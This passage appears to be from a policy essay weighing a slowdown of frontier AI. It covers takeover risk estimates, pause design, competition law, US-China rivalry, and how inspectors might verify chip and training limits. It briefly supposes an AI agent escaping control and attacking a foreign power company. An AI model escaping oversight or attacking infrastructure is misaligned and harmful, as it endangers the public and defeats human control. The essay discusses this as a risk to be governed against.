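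Supporters of a slowdown generally have the larger catastrophes in mind. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, believes that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that people should probably slow down now so that they can build the security and governance they will need to slow down more sharply later. He sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI but speaks for himself.

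The writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that agents act of their own volition. They accept that AI creates dangers but expect less sweeping measures to be enough. Someone who shares their view can support better sandboxes and faster patching while opposing a general delay. Christiano's estimate is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases, but his conclusion doesn't depend on a figure near 50%. Even a risk of a few per cent would justify a long delay that removed most of it.

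A pause in development is easier to justify if it is tied to a specific task, such as proving that a sandbox can contain a system, because people can tell when to end it. Irreplaceable, a campaign group that wants to halt all frontier development, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, AP reports. But Congress may not use the time, and chips and training methods would keep improving in the meantime. When the pause ended, developers might make one large jump in ability instead of several small ones that people could test.

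### Competition law

An agreement between AI companies to slow development could be illegal. American and European law restrict agreements between competitors to limit output or delay products, because such agreements usually let companies charge more for less. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to release a stronger model before June, they could look like a cartel, whatever their reasons.

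Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be possible under EU law if they don't stop new companies from entering the market or growing. An agreement to test every agent in a closed network would be easier to defend than an agreement on release dates, because a company that met the standard early could still release early, but it would also slow development less.

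Governments can reduce this antitrust risk. If Congress set the limit, companies could obey it without making an agreement among themselves. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements approved and supervised by the government. The United States used the act to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has good reason to be suspicious of such exemptions, since one for safety talks could also shield a secret agreement on prices. Officials could reduce that danger by attending the meetings and publishing the minutes.

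### Rivals and verification

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is competition with China. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If American companies were nine months ahead, a three-month pause would leave them six months ahead, but a year-long pause could leave them behind.

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The announced plan did not include limits on training, but the channel could still be useful in an emergency. If an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack and help stop it. A joint slowdown would require much more trust, or a way to catch cheating.

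Inspectors would probably begin by counting advanced chips, which are easier to find than software. The United States has had trouble tracking even these. According to Lau and colleagues, American officials have investigated the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, over allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November, Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad.

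A small secret cluster could still train a large model if it had enough time. On the chips in the earlier cost example, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 in about nine and a half months. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the smaller cluster would use only 15 megawatts, so it could pass for an ordinary data centre.

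But inspectors don't need to find every secret cluster immediately. If they had a 30% chance of finding the smaller one in each three-month period, their chance of finding it within nine months would be about 66%. A government that expected those odds, and expected to lose access to foreign chips if caught, might decide not to cheat. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and inspectors could use the same method.

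Location checks would not show what the chips were doing. The same chips can be used to run a customer service model one day and train a forbidden model the next. To detect forbidden training, inspectors would need access to records of the computing, which companies and armed forces would want to keep secret. The two countries could therefore verify a limit on the number of chips in one place more easily than a ban on AI that designs its successor.
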